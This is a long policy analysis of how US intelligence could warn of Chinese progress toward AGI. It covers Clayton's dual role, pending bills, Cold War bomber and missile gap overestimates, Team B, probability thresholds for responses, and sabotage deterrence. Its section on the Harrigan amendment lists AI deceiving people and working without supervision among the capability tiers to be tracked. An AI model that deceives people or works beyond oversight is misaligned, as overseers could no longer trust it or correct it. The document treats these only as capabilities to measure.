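*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Clayton had by then received mostly positive reviews in Washington and that the group was focusing on what it could do under existing law. Some Democrats were unimpressed. Representative Lori Trahan said the group lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

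### Can Clayton both advise and decide?

A different objection is that Clayton now both advises the president on the threat and leads the policy that responds to it. He is the president's principal intelligence adviser as Director, and he is also supposed to help keep America in the lead as head of the Super Intelligence Force.

Clayton has already taken a side on the main policy question. In September he called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause in its development because other countries were continuing. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he told CNBC, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. After Trump appointed him, he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

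Suppose analysts conclude that China is two years behind and that its best laboratory has stalled. That would weaken the argument that the United States can't risk slowing down, and Clayton would have to present the finding to a president he had been advising to press ahead. He might do so fairly, but his staff would know his views and might hedge the finding before he saw it. People who wanted a slowdown would also have trouble trusting a report that China was close.

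An intelligence chief with strong views on policy can still be a good judge of a threat. John McCone, who ran the CIA in 1962, wanted a tougher policy on Cuba, and he correctly suspected that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles there when his own analysts thought it unlikely. William Casey, who ran the agency in the 1980s, also had strong views on policy, but Secretary of State George Shultz came to distrust the intelligence Casey gave him. Casey's case may be more relevant, because a warning fails if the people who receive it don't trust its source.

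A practical argument for the double role is that warnings often fail because nobody important listens, and Clayton now leads the meetings where officials discuss what to do about AI. An independent officer with an accurate report but no access to the president would be less useful. There is also no public evidence that Clayton has altered or suppressed an assessment.

The government could keep most of that benefit by having somebody else sign the assessments. The chair of the National Intelligence Council could send each one to the president and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time. Clayton could attach comments but not edit the text. This would help only if he could not easily dismiss the chair for an unwelcome conclusion.

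### What Congress has proposed

The bills before Congress would move parts of this work around without naming an owner.

| Provision | What it would do | What it would mean for AGI warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harrigan amendment | Create a Pentagon cell to follow adversaries' AGI | The nearest thing to an owner, but inside a policy office |
| Senate bill, section 302 | Repeal the law behind the National Intelligence Management Council | Weaker legal basis for coordinating the agencies |
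| Senate bill, section 303 | Close several coordinating bodies in or around the ODNI | Fewer places to put the job |
| Senate bill, section 611 | Create a task force to warn of an attack on Taiwan | A model that Congress could copy |
| Senate bill, section 704 | Have the NSA's center offer a test-bed for AI security research | More contact between the NSA and companies |
| Senate bill, section 709 | Require intelligence analysis before exports of AI technology | Regular analysis, but tied to licences |
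| House intelligence bill | Designate a chief AI officer for the intelligence community | A possible owner, though the job is mainly about coordination |

Harrigan's cell would follow the progress of China and other designated adversaries toward AGI. It would be entitled to timely reporting from the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and would keep a classified database of China's military AI programs, including their key people, suppliers and likely timetables. This is close to the 2022 watchboard, with secret evidence added.

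However, the cell would cover only AI for military and intelligence use, so it might not cover a civilian laboratory. The cell would have to produce a full assessment at least once a year, which is not often enough if the leading laboratories' abilities double every four months.

A bigger problem is that the cell would work for the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose main job is getting the armed forces to use AI. That official would also assess whether the Pentagon should run its own secret project to build AGI. A report that China was close to AGI would strengthen the case for such a project, which is the conflict of interest that worried Hastings-Woodhouse.

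The amendment's best idea is to divide AGI into tiers. The Pentagon would define each tier by abilities that matter for security, such as carrying out cyber attacks, helping with biological weapons, working without supervision, deceiving people and doing research that leads to more powerful AI, and would use the tiers to decide what intelligence to collect. Spies could then look for evidence of one ability, such as running a month-long research project, instead of AGI in general. But the definitions would apply only inside the Pentagon, so the CIA might use different ones. An agency that owned the warning for the whole government could set one scale for everyone.

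Section 302 concerns the National Intelligence Management Council, which is easily confused with the National Intelligence Council. The management council's members coordinate the agencies' work on particular regions and subjects, while the National Intelligence Council writes estimates. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would repeal the law that established the management council but would not order the Director to close it, so a Director who found it useful could probably keep it.

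Section 303 would also end the Joint Intelligence Community Council, through which cabinet secretaries advise the Director, and would make the Director wind down a unit that promotes innovation in the agencies. Neither tracks AGI, and closing little-used committees may save time. But the Senate committee is shrinking the most natural office to own the warning without giving the job to anyone else.

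Section 709 would make the Director analyse the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence. To do that well, analysts would need to learn who would use the chips and for what, which would also help with warning. But they would have to schedule their work around export applications. If 200 qualifying applications arrived in a year, analysts would have to finish almost four analyses a week, whether or not any buyer was near AGI.

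Section 611 of the same bill is a better model for Congress. It would have the Director and the Pentagon's intelligence chief set up a task force to coordinate indications and warning of Chinese military aggression against Taiwan. The task force would have one subject, two named leaders and agencies that already collect the evidence. None of the 11 sections in the bill's AI chapter creates anything similar for AGI. One reason may be that an attack on Taiwan is much easier to define, and an AGI task force would need something like Harrigan's tiers before it could start.

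None of this was law at the end of November 2026, and it is unclear whether the version of Harrigan's amendment that the House adopted kept the cell and the tiers. The House Intelligence Committee's bill would also expand the NSA center's role, so that part has support in both chambers. Legal 500 reported a growing risk that the Pentagon would operate for the whole year under a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's funding and usually rules out new programs. In that case, even if Harrigan's cell became law, the Pentagon might have to staff it by moving people from other work.

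### Two older warning offices

American agencies have tried both a standing committee of experts on one technology and a single officer responsible for warning about everything. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which had its present name by 1950, grew out of the committee that in July 1949 misjudged when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Its members came from the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built America's bombs. They pooled their evidence, wrote joint reports on foreign nuclear programs and judged whether a suspicious explosion had been a nuclear test.

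The nuclear committee outlasted the Cold War, probably because it had a narrow subject and a steady supply of evidence that no agency could interpret alone. The bomb-makers' seat also mattered, because it put them in the same room as the people who had stolen secrets about the technology. But a committee can settle an argument only if its members are willing, and this one did not resolve the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes before the estimate of October 2002.

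The National Intelligence Officer for Warning had almost the opposite strengths. The director of central intelligence created the post in 1979, four years after the Watch Committee ended. The officer looked across every region for dangers that specialists might have missed, and could warn senior officials without waiting for all the agencies to agree. On 25 July 1990 Charles Allen, who then held the post, put the chance of an Iraqi attack on Kuwait at about 60 per cent. Iraq invaded eight days later. Officials had largely discounted the danger, partly because Arab leaders had assured them that Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

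James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the post in 2011, and the officers responsible for particular regions and subjects took over its work. The change reflected the same principle as the CIA's view that every analyst is a warning analyst. It made the people who knew the most about each country responsible for warning, but left nobody with warning as their only job. A subject that belonged to no region, like AGI, could easily go uncovered.

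Warning of AGI should combine the two approaches. A standing committee would include the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Energy Department and CAISI, with CAISI scientists who hold security clearances taking the role that the bomb-makers had. Its chair would work full-time on AGI and could issue a warning without unanimous agreement, as Allen could, as long as the text recorded any dissent. The Director could create the committee without a new law, although a law would make it harder for a successor to abolish.

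The National Intelligence Council would be the best place for the committee if Clayton gave up one of his two jobs or Congress protected the chair from dismissal. Otherwise, the CIA would be the safer choice. Its conflict of interest would become serious only if the president ordered it to act against a foreign AGI project, whereas Clayton already has a conflict of interest.

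## How do warnings about a rival's progress become exaggerated?

The agency responsible for the warning could overstate how close China is to AGI. American analysts overestimated Soviet bombers and then missiles in the 1950s, and a panel of outside experts overestimated Soviet power again in 1976. Historians can now compare these forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955, foreign observers at a Soviet air display watched formations of a new heavy bomber, the Bison, fly past. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that the same ten aircraft apparently circled back in different formations, so the observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some of an air force's bombers are always under repair, analysts assumed that the Soviets might have as many as 40. They then overestimated how quickly Soviet factories were building more.

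Between 1955 and 1957, US agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. It never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* by Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA.

U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers, and the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* describes how the U-2 photographs proved this wrong. Analysts were slower to lower their forecasts. In 1957 they still expected the Soviets to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers by 1959, and they did not cut this to between 100 and 150 until 1958, as John Eisenhower told a White House colleague in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

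In the same years, analysts underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers that threatened Europe. They expected it to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice that many. Garthoff thinks the analysts assumed that Soviet planners shared America's priorities. Americans worried most about weapons that could reach the United States, while Soviet planners worried about the American and allied forces based near their borders.

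### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, US analysts forecast up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. They later lowered the forecast, but it remained far too high. The table shows the number of launchers ready to fire, using figures from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history.

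| Date | Actual | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, was reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. It needed enormous support facilities and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders therefore deployed only a handful and waited for a smaller missile. American analysts saw that SS-6 tests were continuing and assumed that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely. They also believed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, when he announced in February 1959 that factories were mass-producing ICBMs.

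CIA analysts estimated from the American missile program that a large Soviet one might need up to 500,000 construction workers, but they could find no trace of such an effort. Air Force intelligence officers replied that the United States was missing the evidence, which was possible because U-2 planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union. In early 1960 a working group from several agencies examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the known test range.

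In August 1960 the US intelligence agencies could not agree on how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963, so they issued three forecasts. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, favoured 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. Even the lowest forecast was more than twice the actual number.

Satellite photographs settled the argument. The first usable ones came back that same month, and over the next year satellites covered far more ground than the U-2 had. In May 1961 the CIA also circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, who called the missile gap a hoax. By September analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty.

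The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a new estimate issued on 21 September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. This was still too high, as the true number that summer was four. But its new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 proved accurate, as the Soviets had 91 by then. The Air Force dissented again, insisting that the Soviets had already had about 50 in mid-1961.

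### Why the forecasts were too high

Analysts preferred to assume the worst when evidence was missing. Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, whereas an overestimate would only buy too much insurance. This habit is more misleading than it looks, because a forecast usually combines several assumptions. Suppose analysts estimate a laboratory's progress by multiplying its chips, the efficiency of its methods and the share of its chips it uses for research. If they set each of the three 50 per cent too high, to be safe, the result is too high by this factor:

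1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

If each of the three worst-case figures has a one in five chance of being right, and the three are independent, the chance that all are right is less than 1 per cent. A president who saw only the final number wouldn't know how unlikely it was.

Budgets also affected the forecasts. The Air Force flew the bombers and operated the land-based missiles that Congress would buy in response to a Soviet lead. It made the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. Parkinson and Potter found that the dissents in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the State Department's intelligence bureau, which bought no missiles, made forecasts nearly as high as the Air Force's.

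Politicians made it harder to correct the error. When the agencies lowered their forecast in early 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson called Dulles to a hearing to explain why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Johnson and Senator John Kennedy both ran for president that year, and Kennedy won after making the missile gap a campaign issue. An official who lowers an estimate in an election year can expect people to accuse him of hiding a danger, even if he has good evidence.

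The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the way Soviet missile and space successes affected everybody, including analysts, legislators and the public. The CIA had an obvious reason to take this view, but the dates support it. Forecasts made between 1954 and early 1957 were nearly right about when the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready. Analysts moved the date earlier only after the Soviet missile test and Sputnik.

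The Air Force also inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet weapons. Its intelligence chief thought Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority and would therefore build as many missiles as they could. Soviet officers made a similar mistake about the United States. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* includes their account of studying satellite photographs of American missile silos. Because the silos were close together and poorly protected, the officers concluded that the missiles would not survive an attack and must be meant for a first strike.

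### Team B

After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, analysts began to underestimate them. In 1964 they forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, but the Soviets had 1,371. Even the Air Force had expected no more than 900. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had already chosen to build far more than that.

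These underestimates led critics to argue that the CIA was complacent. In 1975 a board of outside advisers to President Ford proposed that independent experts examine the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, and three panels began work. One studied missile accuracy and another studied air defences. The third, which studied Soviet objectives, became famous as Team B.

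Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, among those present. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. In 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

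Garthoff finds that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that every error exaggerated the Soviet threat. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It also described a relentless build-up just after Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. When it found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines, it treated the absence as ominous. This reasoning can't be proven wrong, because both evidence and its absence count as signs of danger.

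Team B also overlooked the American build-up. It saw the Soviet build-up as far more than deterrence required. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, concluded that outside review was legitimate but that the choice of Team B's members had predetermined the result. It also criticised the CIA for sending fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Someone leaked Team B's conclusions to newspapers in December 1976, three weeks before Jimmy Carter became president, as The New York Review of Books recounts. The committee never identified the leaker. It rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official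 estimate around "180 degrees", so the leak may have influenced the public more than the report influenced the analysts.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that Team B identified faults that persist today, such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each weapons program in isolation. The Senate committee also found some of Team B's points valid. These are fair criticisms of how analysts worked, but they do not justify Team B's conclusions about Soviet intentions.

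### Who says China is about to win?

People who warn about China's progress in AI want different things from Washington. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was not wide and was narrowing, and in the same submission asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train models on copyrighted material. The chip company Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China. In November 2025 its head, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, but within hours he softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind".

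Other claims came from government and research. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its 12 members, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells software to the Pentagon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a small group of researchers and officials helped bring about the export controls of October 2022. Several people in the group came from universities and a government commission on AI rather than AI companies, so they may have believed what they said. The article also describes how senior members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT appeared.

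Knowing what someone wants doesn't tell you which way they will exaggerate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips, which gives its head, Dario Amodei, a reason to exaggerate their progress. Yet in January 2025 he played down DeepSeek's achievement while arguing for tighter export controls. Groups that want to slow AI development are tempted to play down China's efforts, because a slowdown is easier to defend if China isn't racing. Chinese executives exaggerate too. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, which sells computing to AI developers, has called AGI a certainty.

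### Does China want AGI?

CNAS approached this question using four interpretations of what is happening in China. It concluded that none was enough on its own, and that China's approach might be best understood as "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four.

Other researchers disagree, and with more certainty. Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown hold that China is pursuing AGI as a matter of state policy, partly by routes other than large language models. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, reaches a similar conclusion from official documents. China's national AI plan of 2017 already listed "general artificial intelligence" theory as a research topic. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute devoted to AGI, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai divided AGI into subfields in April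 2025. In August the national government published its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Johnson thinks that spreading AI and inventing better AI are parts of the same Chinese strategy. Using AI in factories earns money and public support, and advanced research frees China from dependence on foreigners. On his reading, evidence that Beijing wants practical AI doesn't rule out an interest in AGI.

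Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls the United States "obsessed" with a race to AGI and argues that Chinese companies are pursuing something different, even as they rush to build world-class models. Panellists at a meeting of the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also warned against seeing the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

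Johnson's evidence of an ambition to build AGI is strongest for the city of Beijing, which founded an institute for AGI and named AGI as a goal, and weaker for the national leadership. None of the passages he quotes from the "AI+" plan mentions AGI. He calls the abilities it describes "AGI-adjacent" and infers the goal of AGI from them. He also treats a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping as assuming that ambition, though he acknowledges that Xi did not use the term. Some of the local competitions he cites were for applications of "general AI", and the Chinese phrase does not necessarily mean AGI.

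Chan's view also has a weakness, because policymakers' goals may not determine whether China develops AGI. DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, and a Chinese company could do so while its government was focused on factories.

Analysts would learn more about Beijing's priorities from where the chips go than from more policy documents, which are unlikely to settle the question because both sides can explain almost any of them. If Beijing wanted AGI above all, it would probably concentrate its best chips in one or two laboratories, even if hospitals and factories had to wait, rather than distribute them widely, as it would if it mainly wanted to spread AI. A shortage of chips makes this a better test, because Beijing can't easily do both.

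### Warnings that were too low

People also underestimate progress in AI. Washington underrated DeepSeek before January 2025, and those who expected slow progress have often been wrong. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. They expected a score of about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the best model scored about 50 per cent.

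Some warnings about China's AI progress were exaggerated, but not all. The claim in 2025 that China had overtaken the United States contradicted measurements that showed it some months behind, though there was evidence that China was catching up in some areas. The claim that Beijing has a secret crash program to build AGI is unproven, and treating the lack of evidence as support for it would repeat Team B's mistake.

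Analysts may also overcorrect for a recent error. After overestimating the number of Soviet missiles until 1961, U.S. analysts underestimated it from 1963 to 1968. Officials embarrassed by DeepSeek may now be too quick to believe the next report of a Chinese breakthrough.

### Can a false gap start a real race?

It can if each side responds to what it thinks the other is doing. Suppose that for every extra dollar each government believes the other is spending on AI, it spends a further *k* dollars of its own. American analysts then overstate Chinese spending by $10 billion and never notice. Washington spends more because of the error, Beijing responds to the real increase, Washington responds to that, and so on. When both have finished adjusting, China's true spending has risen by:

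$10 billion × *k*² / (1 − *k*²)

If *k* is 0.5, China spends $3.3 billion more than it otherwise would. If *k* is 0.9, it spends about $43 billion more, over four times the original mistake. American analysts could then point to real Chinese spending as proof that they were right to worry. The model leaves out limits on what each side can do, such as export controls that might prevent China from buying the chips it would need to respond.

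Soviet records provide some evidence that warnings about a rival can be exaggerated. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that American analysts in the 1970s greatly overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The Soviet Union could not have launched a successful first strike and probably never tried to gain that ability. Yet Podvig considers the resulting sense of vulnerability largely responsible for the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

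The missile gap is a less clear example. Most of the American build-up came after September 1961, when officials already knew the gap did not exist, so they must have had other reasons. Garthoff's broader criticism still applies. He writes that American estimators almost never considered how their own country's actions, including its response to their estimates, might change what the Soviet Union built. An estimate of China's AI plans could include a short section on how Beijing would probably respond to what Washington was considering.

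OpenAI and Anthropic would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry, so a false report about China's progress would not be the main cause of their race. Such a report could do more harm by persuading a government to drop a safety rule or start a secret project.

### Do the safeguards work?

The remedy with the best evidence is making people show their assumptions. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that the Soviet armed forces had 3.6 million members, while American analysts put the figure at 4.3 million. Dulles asked for a new study, and the CIA pressed each military service to justify its numbers in detail, which in many cases they could not do. Within months the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was substantially correct. The working group on missile sites had a similar effect when it made the Air Force hand over its private list of suspected sites. In both cases officials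 with security clearances did the checking, so the method doesn't depend on publishing secrets, though publishing would add more critics.

Competing teams have a mixed record. The Senate committee found that the two technical panels of 1976 had a useful exchange with the CIA's analysts, but Team B's panel on Soviet objectives did not. The technical panels had narrower questions, and the members of the objectives panel had mostly made up their minds beforehand. The committee sensibly recommended closer supervision and panels with a broad range of views, but it did not test the idea. Competition also fails if nobody can tell which team is better. In 1960, the Army and Navy's estimate was closest to the truth, but Dulles chose a higher one.

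Stating confidence in a forecast helps only if the stated range reflects the real uncertainty. All four joint forecasts of February 1960 in the table were far too high. Three of them were given as ranges, which were much too narrow. In 1970 analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have between 1,350 and 2,100 ICBMs. The eventual figure, 1,601, fell within that range, but Garthoff thinks the range was too broad to be very useful.

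Scoring forecasts once the outcomes are known can show whether analysts' confidence is justified. One common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability an analyst gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An analyst who said 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower average is better. It is hard to judge an analyst from one forecast, but a hundred can show whether events she calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time.

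Evidence for scoring from outside AI is encouraging. A 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were quite accurate, and that the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. In tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, forecasters became more accurate when researchers trained them and put them in teams. Most of these questions were about near-term political events with publicly visible outcomes. Nobody has shown that scoring improves forecasts made years ahead about a secret technology program.

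Agencies could still score the smaller predictions that a warning about AGI would depend on. Johnson and Chan, for example, could each give a probability that by the end of 2027 a single Chinese laboratory will hold a tenth of the country's most advanced chips, or that Beijing will stop its leading companies from publishing models. If one of them did consistently better over 20 such questions, a president would have some reason to prefer that person's view of what China wants.

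## What would a warning be used for, and how certain must it be?

A president who trusted an estimate of China's progress would still have to decide whether the danger was likely enough to act on, and that would depend on the action he was considering. He might order intelligence agencies to collect more information, open talks with Beijing, tighten controls on chip exports, or restrict an American model that China could steal or misuse. He might also sabotage a Chinese project or bomb its data centres. If the warning were wrong, collecting more information would waste some analysts' time, but bombing could start a war between nuclear powers.

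### The threshold for acting

Suppose the danger is real with probability *p*. Acting on a false alarm costs *F*. Failing to act on a real danger costs *M*, which is the harm that acting would have prevented, minus whatever acting would have cost. The president should act if he expects to lose more by waiting than by acting needlessly:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

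*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, he should act once the probability passes 10 per cent. If each does 9, he should wait until it passes 50 per cent. In the table, *M* is fixed at 9 for simplicity and the values of *F* are invented.

| Decision | Main cost of a false alarm | *F* | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | Neglect of other subjects | 0.1 | 1% |
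| Talk to the rival | Concessions made for nothing | 0.5 | 5% |
| Tighten export controls | Lost sales, and a rival that makes its own chips sooner | 1 | 10% |
| Restrict a domestic model | Customers and researchers lose a useful tool | 3 | 25% |
| Sabotage a foreign project | Retaliation | 9 | 50% |
| Bomb data centres | War | 81 | 90% |

In the earlier example of a Chinese laboratory whose researchers stopped publishing, analysts estimated the chance that the laboratory was close to automating AI research. Their estimate was 27 per cent if the three signs were independent and 6 per cent if Beijing had given every laboratory the same secrecy order. Given the costs in the table, either figure would justify talks, but only the higher one would justify tighter export controls, and neither would justify sabotage.

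The threshold also depends on how well the action would work. If sabotage would only delay a project by a few months, *M* might be 3 instead of 9, and the threshold would rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

The formula applies only when the president must decide now, and often he can wait. Suppose he is considering sabotage, the probability is 60 per cent, and either error would mean a loss of 9. Under the formula, he should act, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 9, or 3.6. But suppose a new source will settle the question in three months, and there is only a 10 per cent chance that the danger will become real and unstoppable before then. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 9, or 0.9, so he should wait.

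### Why one warning can't serve every decision

The decisions require different facts as well as different degrees of certainty. Before talks, a president would want to know who in Beijing could agree to a limit. A saboteur would need to know which computers mattered and how to reach them. Export controls work slowly because a laboratory can keep using the chips it already has. Officials would therefore need a warning years ahead, when the evidence was weakest. If an agency waited until it was 50 per cent sure before warning anyone, its warning would come too late for export controls and still be far too uncertain to justify bombing.

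The agency should therefore report its probability, with the evidence behind it, and let leaders weigh the consequences. If analysts raise their estimate because a miss would be terrible, and the president sets a low threshold for acting for the same reason, they count the harm of a miss twice. Analysts of Soviet missiles habitually assumed the worst in this way.

People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the costs, and better intelligence can't settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks AGI could never do much harm would put *M* near zero and reject almost any action. Barnett lists 15 ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. If *M* were 891 instead of 9, the threshold for sabotage would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

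Even a very large *M* doesn't justify every response, because a response that led to nuclear war would also be a catastrophe, so *F* might be just as large. Barnett recommends measures that cost relatively little today. His argument supports tracking chips early much better than it supports attacking anyone on thin evidence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to deter rivals by threatening sabotage they hope never to carry out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would threaten to disable a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that a state expecting this threat would not try to dominate in the first place. They call the result Mutual Assured AI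 Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their own summary in Time, describes the United States threatening cyberattacks on data centres if China were close to building an AI that could keep improving itself. They want Washington to expand its cyber forces and its surveillance of rival AI programs.

The surveillance is essential, because a threat deters only if the rival expects sabotage when it makes a bid for dominance and expects to be left alone when it doesn't. Suppose American agencies would detect 60 per cent of real bids in time, but would mistake ordinary research for a bid 40 per cent of the time. Holding back would then reduce China's risk of sabotage by only 20 percentage points. If the agencies detected 90 per cent of real bids in time and mistook ordinary research for a bid 10 per cent of the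 time, holding back would reduce the risk by 80 points.

Under nuclear deterrence, a government needs to know only that someone has launched missiles at it, whereas under MAIM it would have to judge how far a rival's research had progressed. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, raises this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that a state might miss a real bid for AI dominance, or misread a harmless project and attack it.

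David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting to act until AI is improving itself would be too late, and that self-improvement is too ambiguous a trigger. He wants a line that rivals would cross earlier and more visibly. This would give more time, but the trade-off is that while very large training runs are easier to see than self-improvement, many companies carry them out without seeking to dominate anyone.

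The best defence of MAIM is that a leading AI project is hard to hide, given its size and the weak security at American companies. But MAIM would then become less stable as companies improved their security, which they need to do anyway to stop theft.

China's mistakes would matter as much as America's. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect Xi Jinping to respond to an American bid as Washington would to a Chinese one. A Chinese officer who read that Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's research might conclude that the bid had begun. If MAIM is right, the United States has an interest in letting China see that no such bid is under way.

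### What would justify an attack?

At an online event in early September 2026, a week after CNAS published his report, Jacob Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the NSA should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI. Those measures included strikes before China had built it.

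CNAS's published summary is milder and doesn't mention bombing. The full report, which TechRadar quotes, describes sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack as preferable because it "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and treats bombing as a last resort.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". Global Times objected that the global digital order would collapse if one country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

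In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed China. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

The evidence needed for a strike would be extraordinary, because a president would have to be right about several things at once:

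- The laboratory is close to AGI.
- China would use AGI, or lose control of it, in a way that gravely harmed the United States.
- The targets hold what the project needs, and no copy of the model exists elsewhere.
- Nothing milder would work.

Suppose he is 80 per cent sure of the first, and 80 per cent sure of each of the others if those before it are true. The chance that all four are true is:

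0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

That is less than half of the 90 per cent in the table. Finding a second copy of a model would be especially hard because it would fit on a portable disk.

Even opponents of a strike could support the work Stokes proposes, because officials might learn before a crisis that no intelligence they could realistically get would be enough to justify one. The organisers of RAND's AGI exercises could ask each participant how sure they would need to be before choosing each option, then change the evidence and see whether the answers stayed the same.

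### The June 2026 export control

The US government has already restricted access to AI models because of what they could do. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence without making a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

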